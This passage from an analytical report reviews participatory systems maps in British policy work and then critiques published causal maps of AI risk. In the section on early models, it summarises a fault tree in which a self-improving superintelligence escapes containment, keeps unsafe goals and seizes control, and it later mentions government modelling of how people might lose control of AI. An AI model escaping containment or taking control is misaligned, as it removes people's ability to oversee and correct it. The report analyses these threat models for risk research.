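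A second project had a narrower subject, the Renewable Heat Incentive, which paid households and businesses for heat from renewable sources. *Participatory Systems Mapping in action* (Barbrook-Johnson, 2020) describes how CECAN, the department and a consultancy used a map to help evaluate the scheme. The map marks policies from three departments, so an evaluator could see which other policies might affect the results. CECAN also used bold lines for especially strong or important links, a separate style for unclear ones, and coloured borders for risks and for factors that might change suddenly. Most published maps record less. Only nine of the 123 studies in Blake and colleagues' review marked how strong the links were.

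A map seems well suited to this kind of work. Evaluators have to list the other possible causes of an outcome, so a missing variable does more harm than an extra one, and they do not need the map to rank policies.

Nearly all the praise for these maps comes from the people who made them. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn (2021) present a method from their own centre, CECAN, as novel and suited to complex problems in *Participatory systems mapping for complex energy policy evaluation*. An official from the environment department, which had also worked with the centre, joined Penn, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues (2018) at CECAN's 2018 annual event to give the department's reflections in *Participatory systems mapping*. Officials were evidently interested enough to take part, but a speaker invited to the developers' own event is not an independent judge. An independent evaluator could compare the evaluation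 plans from before and after the mapping and check which changes came from the map.

### Health in urban development

In *How can health be further integrated in urban development policymaking*, Bates, Newberry and colleagues (2025) asked why British government departments give so little weight to health when they make policy on housing, transport and planning. In 2021 they interviewed 37 people, mostly senior officials and advisers, and used the interviews to draw a map of 15 variables.

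In the interviews, a housing department official said that reducing asthma was not the department's responsibility. A health official compared working on healthy environments to "trying to join other people's parties".

Bates and colleagues used the map to identify four areas for change: leadership from senior ministers and officials, responsibility for health in the departments that shape towns, opportunities for health officials to promote their ideas, and the capacity to act. The map helps explain why leadership may not be enough. If the transport department has no duty to improve health and no staff who understand it, little will change even if a prime minister announces that prevention matters. The interviewees had already described most of these obstacles, so the map's main contribution was to connect them.

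The decision was broad, and the study does not rank the four areas. It concludes that action on any of them would probably help and that action on several would help most. It does describe better access to health evidence as more achievable in the short term, but warns that this would not change much on its own. This advice is useful, but it comes from the authors' knowledge of government and could not have come from the map's arrows alone.

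All four main loops are reinforcing, and the map has no balancing loops. Taken literally, it suggests that progress on health would keep encouraging more progress. But Bates and colleagues also say that economic growth takes priority over health, and note that earlier governments made similar promises about prevention. If ministers respond to rising costs by making growth the main goal again, that would be a balancing loop, and leaving it out would make change look too likely.

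The researchers kept quotations to support each variable, which is more than most mapmakers do. They acknowledge that they had few quotations about ministerial support or funding, and kept these variables because the diagram's logic required them. In one worked example, they summarised interviews by linking the lack of responsibility for health outside the health department to the way departments work in "silos", without stating which causes which. They then drew an arrow from responsibility to silos, although silos could just as well be the reason nobody takes responsibility. Readers can spot this only because the researchers published the sentence behind the arrow.

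The researchers checked the map with two public administration experts who also co-wrote the study. The claim that the map adds to existing knowledge is the researchers' own, and the study does not report officials using it to make a decision.

### Takeaways near schools

Between 2009 and 2017, 35 English councils adopted planning guidance to limit new takeaways near schools. Many councils worry about the possible economic effects, which Derbyshire, Medina-Lara and colleagues (2024) mapped in *Planning guidance to limit hot food takeaways*.

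The map shows these effects through five channels: shops and empty premises, government finances, jobs, the vitality of the area, and spending on health and social care. In one chain, a restriction leads to fewer new takeaways, and so to fewer jobs, less income tax and more spending on benefits. In another, better diets eventually reduce the cost of illness. Councillors who had thought only about children's diets or only about jobs could use the map to find other effects to ask about, including possible savings.

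It does not show whether the savings would exceed the losses. Derbyshire and colleagues explain that much depends on what happens to the premises. England had about 198,000 takeaway employees in 2021 and 38,400 outlets in 2022, or roughly five employees per outlet. Suppose a restriction prevents ten takeaways from opening, and any shop that opens instead also employs five people. If other shops take eight of the ten premises, the area has ten fewer jobs than it would have had. If they take four, it has 30 fewer. A council could therefore get a better idea of the likely job losses by checking how quickly empty shops in the area find new tenants.

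Some councils had already considered this. Manchester's policy, for example, allows for a takeaway where premises have been empty for six months. The map may therefore be most useful to councils that are new to the issue. The researchers drew it from their own knowledge and earlier interviews, and reviewed it twice within the project team. They say it can help councils understand the trade-offs, but do not report that any council has used it.

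### Conditions that recur

None of these cases compares officials who had a map with officials who did not, so they cannot prove what makes a map useful. Most of the advice also comes from people who make maps. About half the papers in Blake and colleagues' review discuss involving participants, and most of these cover the benefits while few cover the difficulties. Penn, who worked on the energy maps, also co-wrote the review. Still, several conditions for a useful map recur in the cases and reviews, and the experiments also support some of them.

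Maps are more useful when they address a narrow question. The takeaway map concerns one planning rule, so a reader can follow the rule's effects and see which numbers are missing. The map of urban development covers several departments and many kinds of policy, and the advice drawn from it is to act in several places at once.

The map also needs a named decision-maker who can still change plans. Van den Akker and colleagues report that participants in one project thought mapping would be most useful for planning a new programme, because a running programme was hard to change. They also cite a study of Australian policy-makers who wanted researchers to spend less effort documenting a complex system and more on finding ways to intervene in it.

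Small maps are easier to use, but nobody knows how small they need to be. The urban development map has 15 variables, far fewer than the obesity atlas, and may still be too large for an official to use without help. In the experiments, diagrams of 12 variables were on average no more helpful than no diagram.

Recording the evidence for each arrow lets others correct the map, as in the example of responsibility and silos. Mapmakers should also record the type of evidence. Quotations from 37 people are good evidence of how officials see their work, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a minister changed a department's duties.

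Somebody has to rank the options after the map is finished. Of the 28 studies in van den Akker and colleagues' review that identified leverage points, only nine asked participants to rank them. Such a ranking still depends on opinion, so it works best as a shortlist for closer study. CECAN's *Participatory systems mapping resource guide* describes a 2022 project on cutting transport emissions that recommends combining maps with empirical data. A council considering limits on takeaways could do this by estimating how different versions of the rule, such as a full ban near schools, an exemption for town centres and a restriction on afternoon opening hours, would each affect children's diets, jobs and the council's income.

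## What existing causal maps of AI risk contain

Most published maps of AI risk are not causal loop diagrams. Some are event trees, some show the stages of a process, and some are loops described only in prose. Reddy's account of AI governance is closer to a standard causal loop diagram than most. No government appears to have published a causal loop map of AI risk comparable to the obesity atlas.

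### Early models, 2016 to 2022

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, mapped a single outcome, in which an AI far more intelligent than people gains control and causes a global catastrophe. They drew a fault tree and added influence diagrams to show where people could intervene. The catastrophe requires six conditions:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
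- People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The risk is therefore the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where each p is the probability of one condition given the ones before it. Halving any one of them halves the risk if the others stay the same. A government could act on almost any of the six, but the tree does not show which one a given budget would reduce most.

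Barrett and Baum took the structure of their model from published work on superintelligence. They gave no probabilities, because rigorous estimates would have needed much more research. They list five kinds of intervention: boards that review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, built-in limits on what an AI can do, and AIs that restrain other AIs. It can be unclear whether an intervention would raise or lower the risk. Enhanced people might keep up with an AI, but they might also build an unsafe one.

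Self-improvement is a reinforcing loop, since better AI builds better AI. A fault tree cannot contain a loop, so this one treats self-improvement as an event that either happens or doesn't. The tree shows that self-improvement is necessary for this kind of catastrophe, but not how fast it would go or whether a slower pace would give people more time to contain the AI.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) asked whether AI could threaten humanity's future without reaching human-level intelligence. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example. Their graph connects AI's effects to risk factors and to sources of existential risk.

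In one of their pathways, fear of losing technological leadership creates a sense of an AI arms race. The race discourages international cooperation and safety precautions, and makes armed conflict more likely. The start of this chain is well documented. For instance, they quote a US national commission's warning that America's technological predominance was under threat. They describe the "AI cold war dynamic" further along the chain as only conceivable. They mostly leave out AI's benefits, so the graph cannot show whether AI increases or decreases existential risk overall.

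Also in 2022, the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project published a set of linked diagrams about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Many of the boxes represent disputed questions, such as whether AI will improve in sudden jumps. An arrow between two questions means that the answer to one affects the answer to the other, not that one quantity raises another. The team built the diagrams in software that could also hold probabilities.

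### What came after them

Researchers who wanted to quantify risk mostly used graphs without loops. A popular choice is the Bayesian network, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says these networks are useful because they make conditions explicit, such as when the later stages of a cyberattack can succeed only if the earlier ones do. Analysts can also update the probabilities as test results and incident reports come in.

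The drawback is that the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. In the obesity atlas, 40 variables feed directly into the four key variables, so those four alone would need more than 4,000.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that the graph itself is a strong assumption and hard to validate, and that experts may overestimate the probability of failures that were recently in the news. Attaching probabilities to the graph can therefore make a wrong arrow look better supported than it is.

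In *Dark Speculation* (2025), analysts write stories about AI catastrophes and use them to estimate how likely and how costly such events are. The rules for turning a story into a graph do not allow loops. This suits a story in which each event happens once, but not a years-long race between developers. A modeller can represent such a race in a Bayesian network by repeating every variable for each period, but 15 variables then become 150 over ten yearly periods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) leaves network models with feedback loops to future research.

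Other researchers took up the idea that the danger could build gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with a series of smaller, connected disruptions that eventually cross a critical threshold. Kilian (2024) traces how AI could destabilise trust, shift power and weaken people's ability to make decisions, and recommends scenario mapping and simulation to study how these effects interact.

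*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tries to cover both sudden and gradual paths by splitting the total probability in two:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Here E is an existential outcome and C is a specified catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Gradual and permanent loss of human control could fall under the second term. The two terms can be added because the cases they cover cannot both occur, but those cases can share causes. For example, competition between developers may weaken safeguards that matter in both cases. The formula does not show how a measure against competition would change either term.

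### The maps of 2025 and 2026

Recent work contains many more loops. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), the expert assessment behind the earlier misinformation loop example, comes closest to an official map. Germany's research ministry funded the project, and the authors work for the German Informatics Society. It describes four conditions that shape AI development, seven mechanisms that amplify environmental harm, and three groups of impacts. It connects some of these in four loops, all reinforcing.

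In one loop, companies use AI to sell more, consumption damages the environment, and the profits pay for better AI. In another, people rely on AI to manage farms or fisheries and lose their local knowledge, which makes them more dependent on AI.

The assessment draws on a review of published work and six interviews, two for each of three case studies. Schön and colleagues describe the interviews as illustrations, not primary evidence. The assessment concentrates on harms. By contrast, MIT Sloan's *System Dynamics Seminars* lists a September 2026 talk by John Sterman on modelling the *net* climate impact of AI, which would have to include any emissions that AI helps to avoid.

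In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use their own notation to diagram what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. In their process diagrams, each box is a stage, a solid arrow leads from one stage to the next, and a dashed arrow marks reinforcing or inhibiting feedback. These are not causal loop diagrams, because the boxes are stages rather than variables that rise and fall.

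Some would be easy to redraw as causal loop diagrams. In one scenario, AI agents trade electricity. A good forecast leads a few of them to buy, which raises the price. Agents that follow trends then buy too, and news of the rising price attracts more buyers. The diagram needs only two variables, price and purchases, each with a plus arrow to the other. Agents that sell when the price looks too high would add a balancing loop.

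The scenario assumes AI agents throughout the electricity system, from household appliances to international trading, but similar loops have occurred before. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the 2010 "flash crash", when automated traders on financial markets entered an unexpected feedback loop.

The second scenario is about welfare. One agency's software labels a claimant as high-risk, other agencies' software adopts the label, and the extra checks turn up more infractions, which seem to confirm the label. Darius and colleagues extrapolate from real systems such as SyRI, which the Dutch authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods to look for welfare fraud. AI agents interacted much less in those systems than in the scenario, so the systems are better evidence for the start of the cascade than for the later stages, in which trust in government collapses.

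The study by Darius and colleagues also states a doubtful general rule, that feedback of only one kind, whether reinforcing or inhibiting, makes a system unstable, and that a mixture usually makes it stable. A thermostat uses only inhibiting feedback and keeps a room at a steady temperature. A mixture can also become unstable if the reinforcing loop is strong enough.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams research AI safety, built the stock-and-flow model of pausing AI described earlier. The team began by writing short causal stories. One group then looked for evidence for and against the stories while another drew the connections between the stories. The team kept only variables that helped complete a loop from one of the stories, and only stories that concerned rules limiting AI capabilities and had research behind them.

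In the model, AI capabilities accelerate their own growth. They also help safety research, which has to keep up with them. Growing capabilities cause present harm and future danger. Both increase public grievance and lead to regulation, which slows the growth of capabilities. Activists speed up this balancing loop and industry lobbying obstructs it. Every variable is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a capabilities value of 1 means "full AGI", an AI with general human-level intelligence. The model also replaces individual scandals with a smooth "incident rate", although the public's reaction to scandals is one of its main subjects.

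When the model produced a result that seemed implausible, the team looked for a mistake in the logic. This can catch errors, but it also biases the model towards what the team already expected.

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) gives a mathematical model of a much smaller problem, the loop between public trust in governments' use of AI and controversy about that use. It derives the condition under which trust recovers from a shock. In the simplest version, losing one unit of trust adds p units of controversy, and each unit of controversy removes q units of trust, so trust recovers if the loop's gain, pq, is below 1. The full model also includes people's influence on one another and their initial attitudes. Its condition is exact for the model's equations, but a government would have to measure the strength of these effects before it could apply the condition.

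#### Loops with weak foundations

*Seven Feedback Loops* is an unsigned post about AI and jobs on Futurium, a European Commission website. Nothing marks it as the Commission's own work. Its diagram is a "current reality tree", a management tool that links statements about present conditions. In the main loop, firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and the firms respond to falling revenue by cutting costs with more AI.

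The post treats this loop as already active because 40% of employers plan to reduce staff as AI automates work. That supports only the first arrow, and employers may not carry out their plans. The post also reports that AI eliminated 77,999 jobs in 2025, or 491 a day, but at that rate the total covers only 159 days. Even several times as many job losses would be too few to noticeably reduce consumer demand in an economy such as the United States, where more than 150 million people work.

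Six of the seven loops are reinforcing. The seventh is the claim that AI advances faster than institutions adapt, which is not a loop. None of them includes new jobs, lower prices or government support for people who lose work, any of which could counteract the decline. The post then assigns probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% to four scenarios without explaining where the numbers come from. A similar post, Futurium's *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies*, numbers its loops up to L9 but concedes that L7 is not a causal loop in the same sense as the first six.

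Longterm Wiki's *AI Risk Feedback Loop & Cascade Model* puts numbers on its feedback loops. According to the page's summary, AI capabilities grow 2.5-fold a year and safety grows 1.2-fold, and the reinforcing loops are two to three times as strong as the balancing ones. The summary gives no source for these figures. It is stored in a data field called "llmSummary", which suggests that a language model wrote it.

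If both growth rates held for three years, capabilities would pull ahead of safety by a factor of nine. But nobody could check this, because safety has no unit of measurement. We would learn little from the comparison of loop strengths even if it were correct. Suppose a reinforcing loop is twice as strong as a balancing loop, and both act on the same variable at the same speed. If their gains are 0.6 and 0.3, the net gain is 0.3, and an initial change in the variable grows to about 1.4 times its original size. If the gains are 1.8 and 0.9, the net gain is 0.9, and the change grows tenfold.

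Language models can also draw the maps. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) tested this with passages about made-up things such as "refluppers" and "frimbulators", so that the models could not rely on their training data. A small Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, got the signs wrong in several loops and added at least one arrow that the text did not support. That model dates from early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Even a perfect score would mean only that the map matches the text, which may be wrong.

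#### The maps side by side

| Work | Outcome | Structure | Feedback | Numbers | Where the judgements come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Catastrophe caused by a superintelligence | Six necessary conditions, five kinds of intervention | None | None | Published literature |
| Schön and colleagues | Environmental harm | Four conditions, seven mechanisms, three groups of impacts | Four reinforcing loops, in prose | None | Literature and six interviews |
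| Darius and colleagues | Failures in electricity markets and welfare | Stages of a process | Reinforcing and inhibiting | None on the arrows | Scenarios and literature |
| Pause model | Growth of AI capabilities under regulation | Stocks and flows in three layers | Reinforcing and balancing | Chosen by the modellers, with delays | Causal stories and literature |
| *Stability of AI Governance Systems* | Recovery of public trust | Equations | Trust and controversy affect each other | Strengths in the equations | Theories of social influence |
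| Futurium, seven loops | Economic disruption | Tree of conditions | Six reinforcing loops | Probabilities of four scenarios | Unnamed author, mostly web sources |
| Longterm Wiki | Cascading AI risks | Loops with strengths | Reinforcing and balancing | Growth rates and relative strengths | Unsourced in the summary |

Variables and links are easy to count in the obesity atlas, but such counts would mean little here. When a loop is described only in prose, readers have to decide how many variables it contains. For example, "market-driven imperatives" could be one variable or five.

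The reinforcing loops also outnumber the balancing ones, partly because people looking for risks notice ways for harm to grow and have less reason to record what holds it back. A map made this way will tend to make a crisis look likely, whether or not it is.

### One loop, arrow by arrow

Schön and colleagues give sources for every arrow in the main loop of their assessment. The loop has four variables: the concentration of power in a few firms, gaps in governance, market pressure for growth, and opacity, meaning how hard it is for outsiders to learn what AI systems do and how much they harm the environment. Each variable increases the next, and opacity increases the concentration of power, so the loop is reinforcing.

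The arrow from concentrated power to gaps in governance draws on a real case. In the final talks on the European Union's AI Act, negotiators weakened environmental rules that the European Parliament had proposed. Schön and colleagues see this as a sign of the influence that powerful firms can have. This explanation is an inference, since national governments had their own reasons to resist new rules, and an industry of many small firms might have lobbied just as hard through a trade association. Comparing environmental rules in concentrated and fragmented industries would test the link better.

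The arrow from gaps in governance to market pressure is mostly conjecture. The reasoning is that without oversight, practices that damage the environment stay profitable, so firms that avoid them lose out to competitors. Interviewees working on waste-sorting robots said that no standards applied to the AI, and that some customers cared only about how soon the investment would pay for itself. These remarks show that weak rules and commercial motives coexist, but not that one causes the other. Customers would presumably want a quick return under strict rules too. An arrow from gaps in governance straight to environmental damage would be easier to defend.

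The evidence that market pressure increases opacity is more direct. A firm that publishes its environmental impact risks being regulated, drawing criticism from customers and giving its rivals an advantage. One interviewee who studied AI in the oil and gas industry could find little beyond promotional videos and the occasional report based on interviews. An interviewee also said that Microsoft renamed a web page from "AI in Oil & Gas" to "AI in Energy" after a backlash.

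But the assessment also contains evidence against this arrow. Microsoft reported that its emissions had risen 29% since 2020, and Google that its 2024 emissions were 51% higher than in 2019. Firms sometimes publish embarrassing figures, so the effect may depend on the type of information and who is asking for it. Some opacity is also technical, because modern AI models are hard to interpret regardless of market incentives.

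The loop closes only if opacity increases the concentration of power. Schön and colleagues argue that customers who cannot inspect or modify a system must depend on its developer. This is plausible, but they cite other scholars for it and give no example. Elsewhere they explain concentration by the cost of computing power, data and infrastructure, which would favour large firms even if those firms published everything. The arrow might also point from concentration to opacity, because a firm with few rivals can more easily refuse to answer questions.

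Too little is known about two of the arrows to say how strong the loop is. If each of the four arrows had a strength of 0.5, the gain would be 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and the loop would amplify a push by only 7%. At 0.9 per arrow, the gain would be 0.66 and the push would almost triple. Long loops are weak unless every arrow in them is strong, so Schön and colleagues would need good evidence for each arrow to call this loop self-perpetuating, as they do.

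Schön and colleagues also conclude that the cycle shows why isolated interventions fail. A single loop implies nearly the opposite, since breaking any one of its arrows stops the amplification. For example, if independent auditors could inspect firms' data on energy and water, market pressure would create less opacity, and the effect would not travel further round the loop. Concentration would remain a problem for other reasons. Schön and colleagues say that many more paths could connect the four variables. With enough of them, cutting one arrow might achieve little, but they have not described these paths.

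Their best-supported causal claim, which lies outside this loop, is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and so increases its use. Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large gains in efficiency, because those gains encouraged new uses of AI. The cause, effect and mechanism all come from the company's own experience, but a single case cannot show how large the effect usually is.

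### How AI risk differs from obesity

The AI maps do not share an outcome, and several of their outcomes have no unit of measurement. Obesity, by contrast, has an agreed measure, body mass index. It is imperfect, but researchers in Britain and Australia can use it to measure children the same way every year and see whether they are getting heavier.

Counting incidents does not solve this. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that AI incident databases cannot be used to measure risk without knowing how widely the systems are used and what share of incidents get reported. If reported incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, reported incidents per use fall by a quarter. But if people also become half as likely to report an incident, actual incidents per use rise by half.

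Chen and colleagues borrow from public health, where data on disease are often incomplete. They define six phases in how a type of incident emerges. In a case study, they show that a panel of specialists, such as experts on self-driving cars, can combine incident data with their own knowledge to judge which phase a type of incident has reached. This method works for harms that have already begun to occur, but is much less helpful for a catastrophe that has never happened.

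The lack of past cases also makes arrows harder to check. Millions of people have become obese, in many countries and under many policies, so a researcher who doubts an arrow on the obesity atlas can usually find data on it. AI has never caused human extinction, so a map of that risk has to rely on theory and on smaller events that might resemble its early stages. Maps of narrower risks are easier to test because researchers can study flash crashes and faulty welfare systems in detail, although they still have to argue that more capable AI agents would behave in similar ways.

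In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) draw on public health and climate change. They argue that policy-makers face deep uncertainty about AI, partly because of feedback loops such as training new models on text that older models produced. They propose principles that do not depend on a complete causal map, covering when to regulate, how to structure the rules, and what level of risk should trigger them.

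People also change their plans in response to AI policy. Food companies do the same with obesity policy, but many of the atlas's arrows describe bodily processes, such as appetite, that don't change when a government announces a strategy. In AI, almost every arrow depends on the decisions of developers, investors or rival governments. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that a rule becomes part of the environment in which firms choose their strategies, so its largest effects may be ones regulators never intended.

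Such reactions can reverse an arrow's sign. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system, specialists that then adapt it, and a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety investment for each. If the regulator sets a low minimum for the specialists only, the general developer may spend less on safety because it expects them to make up the difference, and the final product could end up less safe than with no rule. A map with a single arrow from regulation to safety would not show this, since the sign depends on how strict the rule is and whom it applies to.

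*From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that AI development may also move to places with weaker oversight if countries adopt different safety standards. The balancing loop, in which harm leads to regulation and regulation slows development, may therefore work well for the whole world but poorly for one country acting alone. The paper adds that governance can steer AI development as well as slow it, and a model that includes only the slowing effect omits this. In Barrett and Baum's tree, even the AI is a strategic actor, because one of the six conditions is that nothing deters the AI.

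The causes of AI risk change much faster than those of obesity. When the obesity atlas was made in 2007, it was reasonable to expect hunger and habit to work much the same way in 2027. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training leading AI models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, an expert who judged a causal arrow five years ago was thinking of models that cost about one-eightieth as much to train. They also repeat a claim that the computation behind prominent AI systems has doubled every 3.4 months for more than a decade. That implies roughly 40-billion-fold growth in ten years, which is far too high, but the slower growth in training costs is enough to make a map go out of date quickly.

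The meaning of the terms on a map can also change. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen defined near-term AI as AI that already existed or that developers had a clear path to building. They wrote before ChatGPT, so the same definition now covers far more capable systems, and any arrow that starts from "near-term AI" now represents the effect of a different cause. An AI map therefore needs a date as well as a source for each arrow, and somebody has to recheck the arrows whenever the technology changes. The atlas took about two years to make, so a team working on AI at the same pace would have to start revising its early arrows before it finished the map.

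## Whether AI risk maps help choose between interventions

A map that soon goes out of date could still be worth drawing if it improved a decision in the meantime. There is very little public evidence that an AI risk map has done so. The people who made the maps mostly describe what they learned by making them, and there is no clear known case of a budget, rule or research agenda changing because of a map. A systematic search of budget papers and consultation responses might still find such a case.

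### Signs of use

The example closest to official use is in *Engineering a Safer World*, a post based on a 2026 conference talk. It gives a first-hand account of work at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024 to model how people might lose control of AI. Some of that work started from a diagram by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose book gave the post its title. Similar modelling now informs strategy and priorities at the Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit. But the post does not name a project that either organisation started, changed or dropped as a result. Leveson's diagrams also differ from causal loop maps in that they show who oversees whom and have no plus or minus signs.

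Germany's research ministry funded the expert assessment of AI's environmental risks, but that doesn't show that the ministry acted on the resulting map. Causal maps may also influence research agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) sorts its priorities by type of work, beginning with risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems, and also by policy area. A causal map could have led a contributor to propose one of these priorities, but showing this would require comparing drafts from before and after the contributor saw the map.

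The record is thin partly because many of the maps date from 2025 or 2026. We know who used the obesity atlas largely because Foresight's staff wrote to organisations and asked. Nobody seems to have done this for an AI map.

### What the recommendations contain

Readers can judge a map's recommendations sooner than its effects. The table applies five checks to the recommendations in four works on AI. The checks are similar to those Theis and White used on English obesity strategies. Only the AI Safety Camp team's model of pausing AI contains a map. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommend that policymakers draw maps, while Kolt and colleagues argue from complexity without proposing a map. The entries are one reader's judgement, and another reader might judge some of them differently.

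| Work | Ranking | Responsible actor | Time frame | Cost | Evidence given with the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause model | Partial | Legislators and political leaders | None | None | One bill as an example, one small simulation |
| *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* | None | Regulators and researchers in general | None | None | None |
| Kolt and colleagues | None | Policymakers in general | "Early", with no date | None | Many citations, including work on pandemics and climate |
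| Knight First Amendment Institute | Only which step comes first | A type of actor for each | None | None | Examples and citations |

By these checks the agendas are diffuse, some more than others. The pause team recommends laws that shorten the delay between an incident and the government's response, but thinks it even more important to amplify the response, for instance through leaders who act before the public demands it. The Knight Institute comes closest to naming owners. It also comes closest to a trade-off, because it would have companies that deploy AI assess only the risks of their own uses, not every risk an AI system might pose.

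Researchers could say which of their proposals a regulator with ten spare staff should start with. It would be unfair to expect as much detail from them as from a government strategy, because they have no budget to allocate.

Some other AI maps lead to even broader advice. *Expert Assessment* concludes from its loops that policymakers must consider systemic risks "in their entirety". An environment ministry could do that by commissioning another assessment, without choosing between interventions. Futurium's analysis of advanced economies does rank measures. It treats safety frameworks and retraining programmes as responses to symptoms and implies that "structural interventions" would do more. This ranking assumes that the loops in the analysis cause the damage.

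Longterm Wiki's *AI Risk Parameter Interaction Network Model*, which connects 22 variables in seven feedback loops, gives a clear ranking. According to its summary, the best places to intervene are "epistemic-health", with a net influence score of +5, and "institutional-quality", with +3. The scores are whole numbers, which suggests they come from counting arrows. If so, they have all the problems of centrality. The ranking also doesn't compare specific policies. A government can't raise institutional quality directly, and would have to choose between measures such as higher pay for regulators and stricter rules on lobbying.

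### The case for treating AI as a complex system

The reasoning behind weak recommendations may still be sound. Kolt and colleagues observe that harm can spread through a connected system, so by the time regulators have full evidence it may be too late to act. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. They would let regulators act on interim results, for example by tightening a safety standard when early tests find a dangerous capability, because the losses from delay often multiply, while the burdens of acting early often just add up.

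One of their examples is a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. Suppose regulators receive a warning that has a 50% chance of being right, and a full investigation would take four weeks. Suspending the tool for that time costs 1 unit a week, or 4 in total. If the flaw is real and the damage starts at 1 unit a week and doubles every week, waiting allows 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of damage. The expected damage is then 7.5, so the regulators should suspend the tool. If the damage stays at 1 unit a week, the expected damage is 2, and they should wait.

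Critics say precaution ignores what society loses when it gives up a useful technology. Kolt and colleagues answer that a proper cost-benefit analysis can itself favour acting early, provided the harm spreads fast. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. A causal loop map can suggest which harms reinforce themselves, but the regulators in the example also need to know how fast the damage grows. The harm from early action can also grow, if a hasty rule drives out small firms and leaves the market to a few large ones.

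Kolt and colleagues would limit such mistakes by making rules easy to revise. They note that the European Union's AI Act does not specify what information would put a system on its high-risk list or take it off, and they think this flexibility may be an advantage. But they also complain that regulators delay decisions by waiting for more evidence. Regulators can do that indefinitely if no rule specifies what evidence would require a decision, so a rule that specified it in advance would suit their argument better.

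*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* describes how companies respond to a rule. In its main scenario, a regulator requires bias audits for high-risk AI systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. Companies then split each decision among several components, none of which is risky enough to fall under the rule. Auditors find nothing wrong with the components, but the whole process still discriminates. Small companies that cannot afford to reorganise leave the market.

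The scenario is invented. The paper describes the pattern as one that people have repeatedly observed but documents no case of it. Still, the mechanism is sound. Suppose a hiring process has three automated filters, and each passes 90 applicants from one group for every 100 equally qualified applicants it passes from another. An auditor who tolerates a gap of 20% would approve each filter. But 0.9³ is about 0.73, so the whole process has a gap of about 27% and would fail the same test.

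A regulator could find this problem without a causal loop map, because the causes form a chain with no loop. It could fix the problem by requiring auditors to test the final decision. The map would be more useful for studying the effect on small companies. If their departure gives large companies more influence over the next version of the rule, the result is a loop that an audit of hiring decisions would not reveal.

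The paper also proposes using maps to identify leverage points, yet it argues that effects in complex systems are often unpredictable. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could pick the leverage points from a map. The paper recommends simulating a policy before adopting it, then monitoring the results and building in ways to reverse course. This is reasonable, but it makes the map a first step towards a simulation, and the choice of policy would depend mostly on the simulation. Monitoring is also useful only if some result would count against the theory. The paper rightly warns that a lack of visible violations does not prove a lack of harm, but a critic who treats both visible harm and its absence as signs of failure cannot learn anything from monitoring.

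The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI policy focuses too much on the models. It compares this to the response to Hurricane Katrina, when the government spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. It recommends that policymakers start with a specific harm, map the technical and organisational parts of the system that produces it, and then decide who is best placed to act on each part.

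The essay applies this to sexual images that people make or share without consent. Model developers can filter what their models produce, websites can remove images, and the law can deter people from posting them. The essay argues that the companies that assemble training datasets are better placed than model developers to remove such images from the data, with help from organisations that work with victims. If 20 developers use the same dataset, cleaning it once means that none of them has to do it separately. The structure of the map therefore gives a reason to prioritise one measure over another, which few arguments for mapping do.

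In this example, the essay gives each task to whoever has the skills and access to do it, which largely avoids the risk that involving more organisations will leave responsibility spread among them with nobody in charge. But most of the measures it describes already existed, so although the example shows that a map can organise a response after the fact, it doesn't show whether officials would have chosen better with one. Harms that arise between companies are also harder to fit into this approach. If every company that deploys AI looks only at its own uses, policymakers would themselves have to deal with a race between companies, and the essay's map of a single harm might not include it.

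### Other ways to set priorities

A ministry that wants a ranking can ask experts for one. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, for example, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied for first place. Surveys are quick and can cover risks for which there is no data, but this one rated the risks separately, even though some of them cause others. If competition pushes developers to release dangerous capabilities sooner, then a measure against competition reduces both of the top risks and should take priority. A causal loop map can show this connection, which the survey leaves out, but showing that the added benefit is worth paying for would also require an estimate of how strong the connection is.

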